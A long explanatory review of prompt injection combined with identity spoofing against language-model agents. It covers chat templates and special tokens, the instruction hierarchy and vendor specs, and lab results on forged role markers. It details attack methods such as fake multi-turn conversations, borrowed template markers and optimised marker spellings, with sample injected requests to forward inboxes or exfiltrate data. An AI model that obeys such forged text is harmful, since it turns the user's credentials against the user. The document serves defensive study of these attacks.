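# Identity spoofing combined with prompt injection in AI models and agents

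## How a model is told who is speaking, and how that can be faked

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. An attacker gets text to the model, and the model follows it as an instruction although the people it serves did not authorise it. Identity spoofing means making text appear to come from a person, agent or component that did not send it. A model reading a web page for a user has little reason to follow an instruction hidden in the page, but it may be much more likely to follow the same instruction if it mistakes it for a message from that user. Most of the practical concern is about agents, which are models connected to tools, because an agent can send mail, run code or spend money based on what it has read.

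Human institutions also need to know who is making a request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) starts with the example of a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but could be catastrophic from a stranger. A clerk with doubts can look at the person's face or call the manager back. A language model usually has only the text in front of it, so the request and the evidence of who made it arrive in the same form, and anyone who writes the request can try to fake the evidence too.

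### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, the paper that introduces a taxonomy of attacks named PIAtlas, write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), u is the user's message, and d is everything the model reads as material: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, stored memories. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. In a direct injection the attacker puts text x into u. In an indirect injection x sits in one of the pieces of d. Either way the attacker looks for the x that makes this probability as large as possible:

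Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ]

R is the model's response, O is what the attacker wants, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O. The attack's success is a probability because models sample their output, so the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next. Experimenters estimate this probability with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

In direct injection, the attacker is usually a user trying to override the developer's instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for a dollar. Indirect injection is an attack on the user by an outsider. In the paper's example, a user asks an email assistant to read her latest message. The message contains a proposal to meet at ten, then an instruction to forward her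 whole inbox to the sender, which the assistant follows.

In the email example, Bob signs with his own name, and the attack works because the model fails to separate the text it is reading from the instructions it has to follow. Once models get better at that separation, Bob needs spoofing to make his sentence look like the user's. A direct attacker has less to gain from spoofing because he already speaks as the user. He can only impersonate a source with more authority, for instance by making his message look like part of the system prompt.

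### From a conversation to one stream of tokens

A chat window displays a conversation as separate, named boxes, but the model doesn't receive that layout. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. "System" marks a message from OpenAI, "developer" one from the company that built the application, "user" one from the end user, "assistant" the model's own output, and "tool" the output of a program such as a browser. The application, not the model, assigns the roles. The role normally depends on the channel through which the text arrived, so text typed into the chat box gets the user role and text fetched by the browser gets the tool role.

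The software then converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes as numbers. It uses a chat template, a fixed format for writing messages one after another. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. In simplified form, the email assistant's template writes an opening marker, the word "user", the user's request, and a closing marker. It then writes two more messages between the same markers. The first has the word "assistant" and the assistant's call to its mail program, and the second has the word "tool" and the complete text of the email. Last, the template opens a new assistant message, and the model starts writing. Everything the stranger wrote lies between the word "tool" and the marker that closes that message.

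If the markers were ordinary text, the stranger could type a closing marker in the middle of his email, followed by an opening marker, the word "user" and a request. The model would receive exactly the same sequence of numbers as if the real user had made that request, and no amount of training could help it tell two identical inputs apart. Edelman and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

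Special tokens prevent outsiders from faking a message marker by typing it. A special token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that only the chat template may use. When the template opens a message, it inserts one reserved number. When an outsider types the marker's characters, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) splits them into several ordinary tokens, some punctuation and some parts of words. The typed marker looks the same on a screen, but the model receives different tokens. This protection works only if the software handles message text correctly. An application that carelessly converts typed markers into special tokens lets outsiders fake them again.

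A model could reliably identify who is speaking by going back to the most recent special token, reading the role word right after it, and ignoring everything else. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could carry out this rule with only two layers. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn the rule, because in ordinary conversations the text under a user label also reads like a user's, and tool results look like tool results. A model that relied on tone, or on anything resembling a marker, would get nearly every training example right and go wrong only when somebody made the cues conflict.

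A typed imitation of a role marker is therefore ordinary text, but the model may still use it as a cue to who is speaking. Ye and colleagues call the resulting error role confusion, in which the model internally represents text as belonging to a role other than its real one. They measured it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify what a model's internal activations encode. They found that the style of a text often had more influence than its label on the role the model assigned to it.

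Even a correct label shows only which channel a message came through, not who wrote it. In OpenAI's definitions, the user role also covers any data that an application wants to give the model, and a developer may submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Wallace and colleagues note that builders of summarising tools often paste a stranger's document into the same message as their own instruction. Users can do this to themselves too. In one Model Spec example, a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line asks the assistant to search her email for social security numbers and send them to an outside address. The message is correctly labelled "user", although the user did not write that line.

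### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, according to Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, language models gave roughly equal weight to every role, which left roles with little effect. They compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, the mode with full control of the machine, so that any outsider's code can reach private data. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of privilege, and Wallace and colleagues proposed the same for language models. Under their proposal, called the instruction hierarchy, system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content.

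Under the proposal, the model still follows a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a user who asks the car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish should get replies in Spanish. If the instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. The proposal is stricter about text from web pages and tools, where it assumes that every instruction is illegitimate.

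They trained the model on examples of the rule. When instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also trained a second model to write injections into search results, and used the answers given without the injections as the training target. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned this way, defended its system prompt against extraction 63% better and resisted jailbreaks over 30% better, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

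*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the scheme to five levels and treats a breach near the top as worse than one near the bottom. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that models also learn the hierarchy without anyone intending it. Much modern training data consists of conversations with role labels in which the assistant nearly always does what the system prompt asks, so a model learns to defer to the system label.

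When models gave all text the same weight, an attacker gained nothing by faking a role. Now that training has tied influence to labels, text that passes for user text gets the user's influence, so *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labelling as a security requirement. Edelman and colleagues distinguish role spoofing, which relies on the model applying the hierarchy, from the many attacks that try to stop a model from applying it.

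Damianakis and Psounis condensed the vendors' published rankings into six tiers. They present the tiers as a summary rather than a standard because vendors disagree on some points.

| Authority | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The platform's or provider's system prompt |
| High | The developer's prompt; definitions of the available tools, with the exception noted in the last row |
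| Medium | The end user's messages and personal settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier turns and working notes, depending on the vendor |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from sub-agents, automatically stored memories, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user message, and tool descriptions and resources supplied through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools) |

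Messages from sub-agents and stored memories are in the bottom row with random web pages because either can carry text that came from a stranger's page, even though an engineer might think of both as parts of the system. The model's own earlier text, in the second row from the bottom, officially has little or no authority. In practice, as Ye and colleagues describe it, the label for a model's private reasoning marks text that the model should trust and act on, since that is the purpose of reasoning. An attacker may therefore gain more from imitating the model's own thoughts than the official ranking would suggest.

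### What developers tell their models about claimed identity

In OpenAI's scheme, a message's authority depends on its role, so a claim of identity inside the text should not raise it. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted passages have no authority by default, and the model has to treat any instructions in them as information. This applies even to a web page whose text claims to come from the user. A genuine system message has authority, but it has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message declares a special "safety testing mode" with all policies switched off, and the correct response is still to refuse the prohibited request.

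OpenAI is similarly cautious about what users say about themselves. Its model may not tailor political persuasion to a particular person, even when a user gives his own age and family circumstances and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the policy by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

The exceptions are difficult because users regularly delegate authority, often without saying so. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature, for example, expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI therefore asks the model to judge how far to trust each source. It ranks an instruction file in the working directory above a stray text file in a downloads folder, and both above a random web page. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences.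 In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company wiki, where an intruder has added a step that disables two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and check. This approach is sensible, but it replaces a rule about labels with the model's judgement of what is plausible, and a forger can make a false instruction look plausible.

These passages come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still treats this ranking of sources as central. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes on other matters, chiefly teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's capabilities, and mention some small edits without listing them.

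Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It gives different degrees of trust to three kinds of principal, the parties whose wishes count: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. It asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to treat instructions in a shared email or a tool result as information, not orders. Anthropic generally prefers cultivated judgement to strict rules, but concedes that firm rules make more sense where going without them would reward manipulation, and impersonation seems a clear case of that. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, lists how to handle claimed authority among the specific questions the document raises.

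Both companies present these texts as goals. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Forged roles, forged senders, stolen accounts

An attacker can forge an identity in two ways. In role spoofing, text in one conversation role imitates another, as when a tool result is written to look like a user message. Sender spoofing uses a false name, account or author field to make a stranger look like an owner, a colleague or the maintainer of a software project. Author and sender fields are metadata attached by the system that delivers the content, and they are only as trustworthy as that system's checks. For example, a platform may verify an account number but let the account holder choose any display name.

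| | Role spoofing | Sender spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is impersonated | A participant in the conversation: the system prompt, the user, the model itself | A particular person or agent: the owner, a colleague, a maintainer |
| Where the forgery sits | In the body of a lower-ranked message | In a name, account or author field, or in a signature |
| Which check it defeats | The model's reading of where one message ends and another begins | The matching of a name to a verified account |

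Role spoofing occurs when, for example, a stranger's email contains a passage formatted as a new request from the user, and the model mistakes it for one. The stranger could instead set his display name to that of the user's boss. The model may then correctly recognize that it is reading an email but still treat the contents as though they came from the boss. Tracking roles perfectly would stop the first attack but not the second. An attacker can also use both in one message.

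An attacker who logs in with a user's stolen password and types into the user's chat window forges nothing in the text. The message comes through the right channel, under the right role and from the right account, because the failure occurred earlier, at login. A model could perhaps detect that the request is out of character, but the message carries no false label. A colleague's stolen mailbox is an intermediate case. The sender field is technically correct, but the message reaches the agent as content fetched by its mail tool, so the hierarchy still gives the message no authority.

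Spoofing also differs from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it breaks no safety rule. If a model has no system prompt, persuading it to produce forbidden content is a jailbreak that involves no instruction to override. The two categories overlap, and an attacker can use a false identity for either, as when a user disguises a forbidden request as a message from the system.

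### How the false identity and the instruction work together

The combined attack starts when an attacker writes text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, a calendar invitation, or a comment on a piece of code. The text contains a request and forged cues that attribute it to someone who is allowed to make such requests. The application fetches the text and correctly labels it as a tool result. If the model relies on the forged cues over that label, it weighs the request as it would the user's own words, then acts on it with a tool call that uses the user's credentials and permissions.

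A spoofed message can make an ordinary request, such as forwarding a document or adding a name to a shared folder. A filter that searches for harmful content may find nothing, because only the source of the message is wrong.

*The Confused Deputy*, a paper Norm Hardy published in 1988, describes a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to change them named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. In computer security, a program that uses one party's authority on another's instructions is called a confused deputy. An agent with access to a user's mailbox is a deputy too, and every prompt injection that ends in an action exploits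 that position. With spoofing, the agent also mistakes who is giving the instructions, an error Hardy's compiler did not make.

A small formula separates the two quantities involved:

chance of compliance = sum over roles of (chance that the model takes the text for that role × chance that it obeys the request from that role)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model complies with a certain request 50% of the time when it attributes the request to the user, and 1% of the time when it attributes it to a tool. An attacker places the request in a tool result. If the model mistakes it for user text 5% of the time, the compliance rate is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5%. If a good forgery raises the 5% to 90%, the compliance rate is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 45%. The increase comes entirely from the model mistaking the source more often, since the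 request and the compliance rate for each attributed source stay the same.

Suppose further training cuts the model's obedience to instructions in tool results from 1% to zero. The first figure falls from about 3.5% to 2.5%, but the second stays at 45% because almost all of it came from text that the model did not recognise as a tool result. Cutting obedience to users from 50% to 25% would halve the 45%, but the model would also refuse half of what it now does for its real user. The remaining options are to make the model better at recognising roles or to limit what it can do when it gets them wrong.

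The formula is a simplification. A model may not assign a passage a single role, and wording that makes a text sound like the user may also make the request more persuasive, so the two factors may not be independent. The formula also covers only roles, and sender spoofing can succeed even when the model identifies the role correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model always recognises the text as a tool result, but obeys 1% of such requests when the author field shows a stranger's name and 20% when it shows the owner's. Faking the owner's name then makes the attack twenty times as likely to succeed.

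## Laboratory tests of text that poses as the user

A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model can distinguish forged messages from its user's real ones, because attacks can fail for other reasons. The model may have recognised the forgery, but it may also have treated the message as genuine and refused a request it would refuse from anyone, or tried to comply and failed because the task was too hard. The rate counts all of these as failed attacks.

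Edelman and colleagues dealt with this problem by also measuring how often each model complies when the real user makes the attacker's request. In their example, a model rejects an injected request for bomb-making instructions. If it would also reject that request from its user, they don't count the rejection as a failure of the forgery. They divide the success rate of forged requests by the success rate of genuine ones, so a ratio of 100% means that the model complies with forged requests as often as genuine ones.

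This ratio fits the formula in the previous section. If a model never obeys requests that it attributes to a tool, the ratio is the chance that it mistook the forgery for a user message. In an invented example, a model carries out 50% of its user's requests of a certain kind and mistakes 80% of forgeries for user messages. Forged requests then succeed 40% of the time, and dividing 40% by 50% gives the original 80%. With real models, the ratio only estimates this chance, because the wording of an attack may also be persuasive.

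### The attack and its control

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that Edelman and colleagues used for their first test. An agent works with simulated email, banking, travel or Slack accounts. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker achieved it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks on their own, as user requests, to check that they are achievable. Edelman and colleagues' baseline extends this check.

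The attacker can put any text into a tool result, for instance by emailing the user or setting up a website, but cannot insert real special tokens. The forgery therefore consists only of imitation markers and text written in the style of a user.

The forged text imitates several turns of conversation. It starts with a fake end to the tool result and a fake assistant reply, as though the model had already answered the user. It then adds a fake user message with a request to repeat the model's first tool call and then carry out the attacker's task. It ends with a fake tool call and the beginning of a fake tool result, so that the genuine closing marker the software adds after the attacker's text seems to close the fake result.

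In the control run, both requests come from a real user, who asks for the first task, waits until the model has finished, and then asks for the attacker's task in a second message. For each model, Edelman and colleagues drew over a hundred random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's workspace family, which covers email, calendar and cloud storage.

| Model | Real user asks (control) | Forged user asks (injection) | Ratio |
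|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, completed the attacker's task in 66.6% of runs when the real user asked for it and in 61.7% when the request was forged. The forged request therefore succeeded about 93% as often as the genuine one.

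Ranking the models by raw injection rate gives a different order. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of forged requests, compared with 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5's rate is low because it was reluctant to do these tasks for anyone, and it did only 28.6% of them for the real user. It obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one, while Sonnet 5 obeyed the forged user about two-thirds as often as the real one.

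Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 responds more strongly to impostors than to users, because the margin of error for its ratio includes 100%. With samples of this size, the differences among the four highest ratios probably mean little too. The gap between those four and the two models near 65% is much larger, though even for those two the forgery had most of the effect of a real request.

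### A test in which attacker and user want the same things

AgentDojo's attacker tasks often look suspicious, such as one that has the agent forward a Facebook security code to an outside address and then delete the email. Others are long; the attacker goals Debenedetti and colleagues designed take from one to twenty steps. Both features lower the raw success rates, even when the model fully treats the forged text as the user's.

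Edelman and colleagues therefore built a second testbed that draws both the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of 24. The tasks involve bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and climate control. In one, the agent reads the latest email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the email gives a time and place, and saves a note if it doesn't. The agent makes one tool call to fetch information and one to act on it, and the attacker's text arrives with the fetched information.

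Every task ends in a specific action, even when its condition is false, and no two tasks in the same setting require the same action. An agent's behavior therefore shows whether it resisted the attack, followed it, or gave up. Without an attack, every model took the correct action over 95% of the time.

The forged user text succeeded in 100% of runs against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% against Claude Sonnet 5, and 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lowest rate was 72.5%, against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks in the pool would do obvious harm if an attacker requested them, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account.

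Raw injection rates on AgentDojo ran from 22% to 62%, far below these figures. Most of the difference comes from the tasks. On AgentDojo, the models completed only 29% to 67% of the attacker's tasks when a real user asked for them, so even a perfect forgery couldn't have succeeded much more often than that. The second testbed's tasks are short and ordinary, so a model that accepts the forgery has little reason to refuse them and is unlikely to fail at them.

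The task mix doesn't explain everything, because the models also rank differently in the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in the second testbed but had a ratio of 96.3% on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio on AgentDojo, but the attack succeeded against it every time in the second testbed. A model's resistance to this kind of forgery evidently depends a good deal on the situation, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that the model will resist it elsewhere.

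### How much the forged format adds

Neither experiment tested the same malicious request without the forged conversation around it, so the results show that a forged user can pass for a real one, but not how much better the forgery works than an undisguised injection.

An attacker's simplest option is to claim to be the user. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) considered attackers who know the user's name and write it into the injected text as a greeting from that person. They found that such knowledge of the system or the victim made injections only marginally more effective. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) instead forged the format of a conversation and compared this with plain text.

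The tests used two kinds of content. The first was a single instruction, preceded by an emphatic demand to ignore everything earlier. The second was an invented seven-turn conversation, which GPT-4.1 wrote for each attack. In it, a "user" and an "assistant" gradually establish that the attacker's action is a necessary step, and the assistant agrees to take it. Each kind appeared once as plain text and once inside imitation role markers. In the version of the single instruction with role markers, the demand went into a forged system message and the instruction into a forged user message.

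The main comparison covered six models with published chat templates: Qwen3-235B, GPT-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2. Chang and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four settings, along with an older benchmark, InjecAgent, which gives the model one poisoned tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. These are the average attack success rates over the six models:

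| Content and benchmark | Plain text | With forged role markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction, InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Single instruction, AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| Seven-turn conversation, InjecAgent | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| Seven-turn conversation, AgentDojo | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The markers raised the average success rate in every row. On InjecAgent, the invented conversation did worse than the blunt instruction as plain text but better with markers. This suggests that some models treated it as a real conversation only when it was formatted like one. On AgentDojo, the conversation had some effect even without markers, mainly because it succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen3.

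The results behind the averages vary widely. With the single instruction, GPT-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo, while Grok-2 rose only from 16.5% to 17.7% on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's increase was small because its own template barely marks roles, so a forged marker carries less authority.

An attacker may not know which model an agent runs on, so the researchers also tried one model's markers on another. This often worked poorly among the six models. GLM-4.5 followed 20.3% of AgentDojo injections in its own format and at most 3.3% in any other model's format. Success generally rose with the similarity between the two models' templates, which the researchers measured by comparing how language models represent the templates internally.

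Attacks on some closed models, whose templates are secret, succeeded more often when they used markers borrowed from other models' templates. On AgentDojo, GPT-oss's markers raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception, as markers from Gemma, its open relative, raised the rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%, and five of the seven templates did worse than plain text. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use can also combine markers from several templates, which beat plain text on all three models Chang and colleagues tested.

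Attacks that imitate the template still beat plain text after random edits to 10% of the template's characters. But when Chang and colleagues replaced the letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, the advantage almost disappeared, and the success rate against GPT-oss-120b fell from 51.4% back to 0.3%. The model receives completely different tokens after this substitution, even though a human reader would hardly notice it.

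### Imitation markers and real ones

The experiment with look-alike letters changed both the text of the markers and the tokens that the model received. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by giving locally run open models the same forged text in two encodings. One encoding turned the forged markers into real special tokens, and the other split them into ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers also lengthens the input, so they ran a control that kept the real markers and added the same number of tokens by splitting ordinary words. This control reduced the attacker's success by at most 1.7 percentage points.

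The table gives their attack success rates on the InjecAgent cases where the attacker wants the agent to call a directly harmful tool. The plain-text version uses ordinary words as role labels.

| Model | Real special tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
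| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Across the first set of cases and a second in which the attacker steals data, imitation markers scored 39 to 66 points lower than real ones on three of the four models. On Llama and Seed-OSS, they also scored lower than plain text. On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, imitations did nearly as well as real markers, with a gap of 8 points in one set and almost none in the other.

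This finding casts some doubt on the earlier gains. Chang and colleagues reached their models through hosted services, and outsiders cannot see how those services convert text into tokens. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a common program for running open models, turns a marker typed inside a tool result into a real special token. Some of the forged markers in the earlier study may therefore have arrived as real ones. Zhan and colleagues also note that their rate of 71.5% for GLM-4.5 with real tokens matches the earlier study's rate on the same benchmark. Since imitations did badly on this model, the match suggests that the earlier markers became real tokens too, but it doesn't prove it. The transfer results are less doubtful, because one model's markers are usually ordinary text to another.

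Edelman and colleagues reply that current models, including closed ones, are still vulnerable to imitation markers when the attacker implements the attack correctly. The two findings are compatible because Zhan and colleagues compared imitation markers with real ones, while Edelman and colleagues compared a forged user with a real user. The two studies also used different models and different forged text.

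An attack's success seems to depend heavily on the forged text. Zhan and colleagues' standard forgery imitates a system message. When they changed the forged role to "user" on GLM-4.5, the success rate with imitation markers rose from 11.4% to 35.8%. In another variant, which is arranged more like the newer attack, a fake assistant message reports that the tool call succeeded, and a fake user message then gives the instruction. With imitation markers, this variant succeeded 94.7% of the time on Qwen3-8B, as often as with real ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it succeeded 45.4% of the time with imitation markers, compared with 100% with real ones.

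In another test, an attacker searched through more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers for each model, none of which produced a special token. The best spelling reached 92.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 70.4% on GLM-4.5 and 72.6% on Seed-OSS-36B, close to what real markers achieved. Each of these spellings replaced every marker with an ordinary token that the model represents by a similar list of numbers. This supports the reply, because a typed copy of the marker is a poor imitation on these models and better ones exist. But the best spellings came from reading the model's internal numbers, which an attacker cannot do with a closed model.

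Reasoning may be another part of the explanation. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before acting. With that switched off, the success rate of attacks with imitation markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while that of attacks with real markers rose slightly. Zhan and colleagues infer that a real marker works directly, because training has taught the model that a new message starts there, whereas an imitation often works only if the model reaches the same conclusion by reasoning. If so, models that reason more might be more vulnerable to imitations, though none of these studies tested that on the newest models.

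On AgentDojo's full tasks, the gap between real and imitation markers was smaller, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The attacks also succeeded less often overall. In the workspace family, even real special tokens succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, while Edelman and colleagues, using a different forgery on other models, reached 22% to 62% with imitation markers. An attack success rate for "forged markers" therefore means little unless the reader knows the exact forgery and how the software handled it.

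### What the attacker needs and what he gains

Many tools escape the text they return, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so they can't be mistaken for formatting. Edelman and colleagues left escaping out of their main tests, arguing that a model should be able to rely on special tokens alone. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results using a data format called YAML, so the figures from these tests aren't comparable with ordinary AgentDojo scores.

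They repeated part of the experiment with escaping. With YAML, the forged user still succeeded 86.6% as often as the real one against GPT-5.4, but the attack failed against Claude Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can therefore stop a particular forgery on a particular model, but the protection depended on the format.

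The tests are also stricter than some real systems because they assume the software never lets an outsider create a special token. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. For 255 of them, the standard setting that splits typed markers misses some of the markers for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. Forgeries built from those markers were less effective than a forged system message, but they worked better as real tokens than as imitations.

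The attacker in the newer AgentDojo tests probably knows more than a stranger would. He must know or guess what the real user asked for in order to write a convincing assistant reply and have the fake user ask for the first tool call again. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker who cannot see the user's request.

The accounts, emails and payments in these tests are all simulated. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks and tools of the second testbed, and no person was there to notice an odd transfer. Test software can also be flawed. Edelman and colleagues found that in over 60% of task pairs, AgentDojo's default software allowed attacks that succeeded before the agent had done anything. They excluded such attacks from their results. These experiments are good evidence of what models do with forged text, but not of how often an attack on a commercial product would succeed.

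An attacker who impersonates the user perfectly gains at most the user's authority. A model that would refuse to help its user build a bomb would also refuse a forged user message asking for that help, although Edelman and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine the forgery with a jailbreak. The user's authority is enough for most attackers, since it covers reading the user's mail, sending messages in the user's name and paying bills from the user's account.

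## Experiments on how much a message's apparent source matters

A system prompt differs from a tool result in several ways. It comes first in the conversation, it has the system role, it may have a heading that labels it a policy, and it reads like something a company wrote. When a model obeys the system prompt and ignores the tool result, any of these differences could be the reason. The forged user messages in the previous section pose the same problem, since they combined imitation markers with a user's style and a position near the end of the conversation. To find out which cue matters, an experimenter must keep an instruction's wording fixed and change one cue at a time.

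### System messages against user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of contradictory formatting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. They combined six such pairs with 100 writing tasks. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, along with the task. They then swapped the two instructions, because models are biased towards some instructions. All six models, for example, leaned towards lowercase text regardless of which message requested it.

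The table shows how often each model followed an instruction when no other instruction conflicted with it, how often it followed the system instruction when two instructions conflicted, and what happened when the researchers labelled the two instructions and added a sentence to the user message to specify which one should take priority.

| Model | No conflict | System instruction wins | Labels and a written priority rule |
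|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 75.1% |

Every model could follow the instructions, but none followed the system message in even half of the conflicts. A ranking written in ordinary text had much more effect than the system role, and it worked slightly better in the user message than in the system message. The two GPT-4o models needed the labels, as the priority sentence alone did not improve their results. These findings are worrying for anyone who relies on roles, because outsiders can also write labels and priority rules.

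However, the system instruction always came before the user's, and the user's instruction was next to the task. The system instruction may have had less influence because it came earlier or was further from the task, and its role may have mattered little.

### Position, role and label

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built the WhoWins benchmark to separate these explanations. Each of its 1,080 scenarios is a small software task with up to five conflicting instructions. The tasks concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format output, what order to run three steps in, and whether to carry out a restricted action. In one formatting task, each instruction asks for a different way of capitalising the names of data fields. A program checks which instruction the reply followed.

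The instructions come from five sources: the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. The policy and the configuration file are both in the system message, or in the developer message for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The saved note is in a user message with its own label. All the instructions are harmless, and WhoWins measures how much weight models give to each source when it is honestly labelled.

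| Experiment | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Which two, three or five sources conflict, and the order of those outside the system message | The pull of a source compared with the pull of its position |
| Operator | The policy is in the real system message, or under the same label in a user message; it comes first or last | The chat role, with wording and label fixed |
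| Boundary | The user's line and the saved note share one message or have one each | The effect of a message boundary |
| Context | Instructions stand alone or inside realistic text | Whether results depend on bare one-line instructions |
| Agreement | Several sources ask for the same thing | The weight of numbers |
| Load | The number of instructions, from two to twelve, and of conflicts | The effect of a crowded prompt |
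| Tiers | Each line carries a priority number, and the prompt says that lower numbers win | Obedience to a ranking stated in text |

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download: five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5 and two from gpt-oss. They ran each Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

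Message boundaries had a large effect. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models favoured the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When each line had its own message, they favoured the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and the later one more often in 16 of the 26 combinations. In an agent's conversation, tool results usually arrive after the system prompt and the user's request, so a model that favours later messages gives an advantage to an outsider who plants text in those results, even if the outsider disguises nothing.

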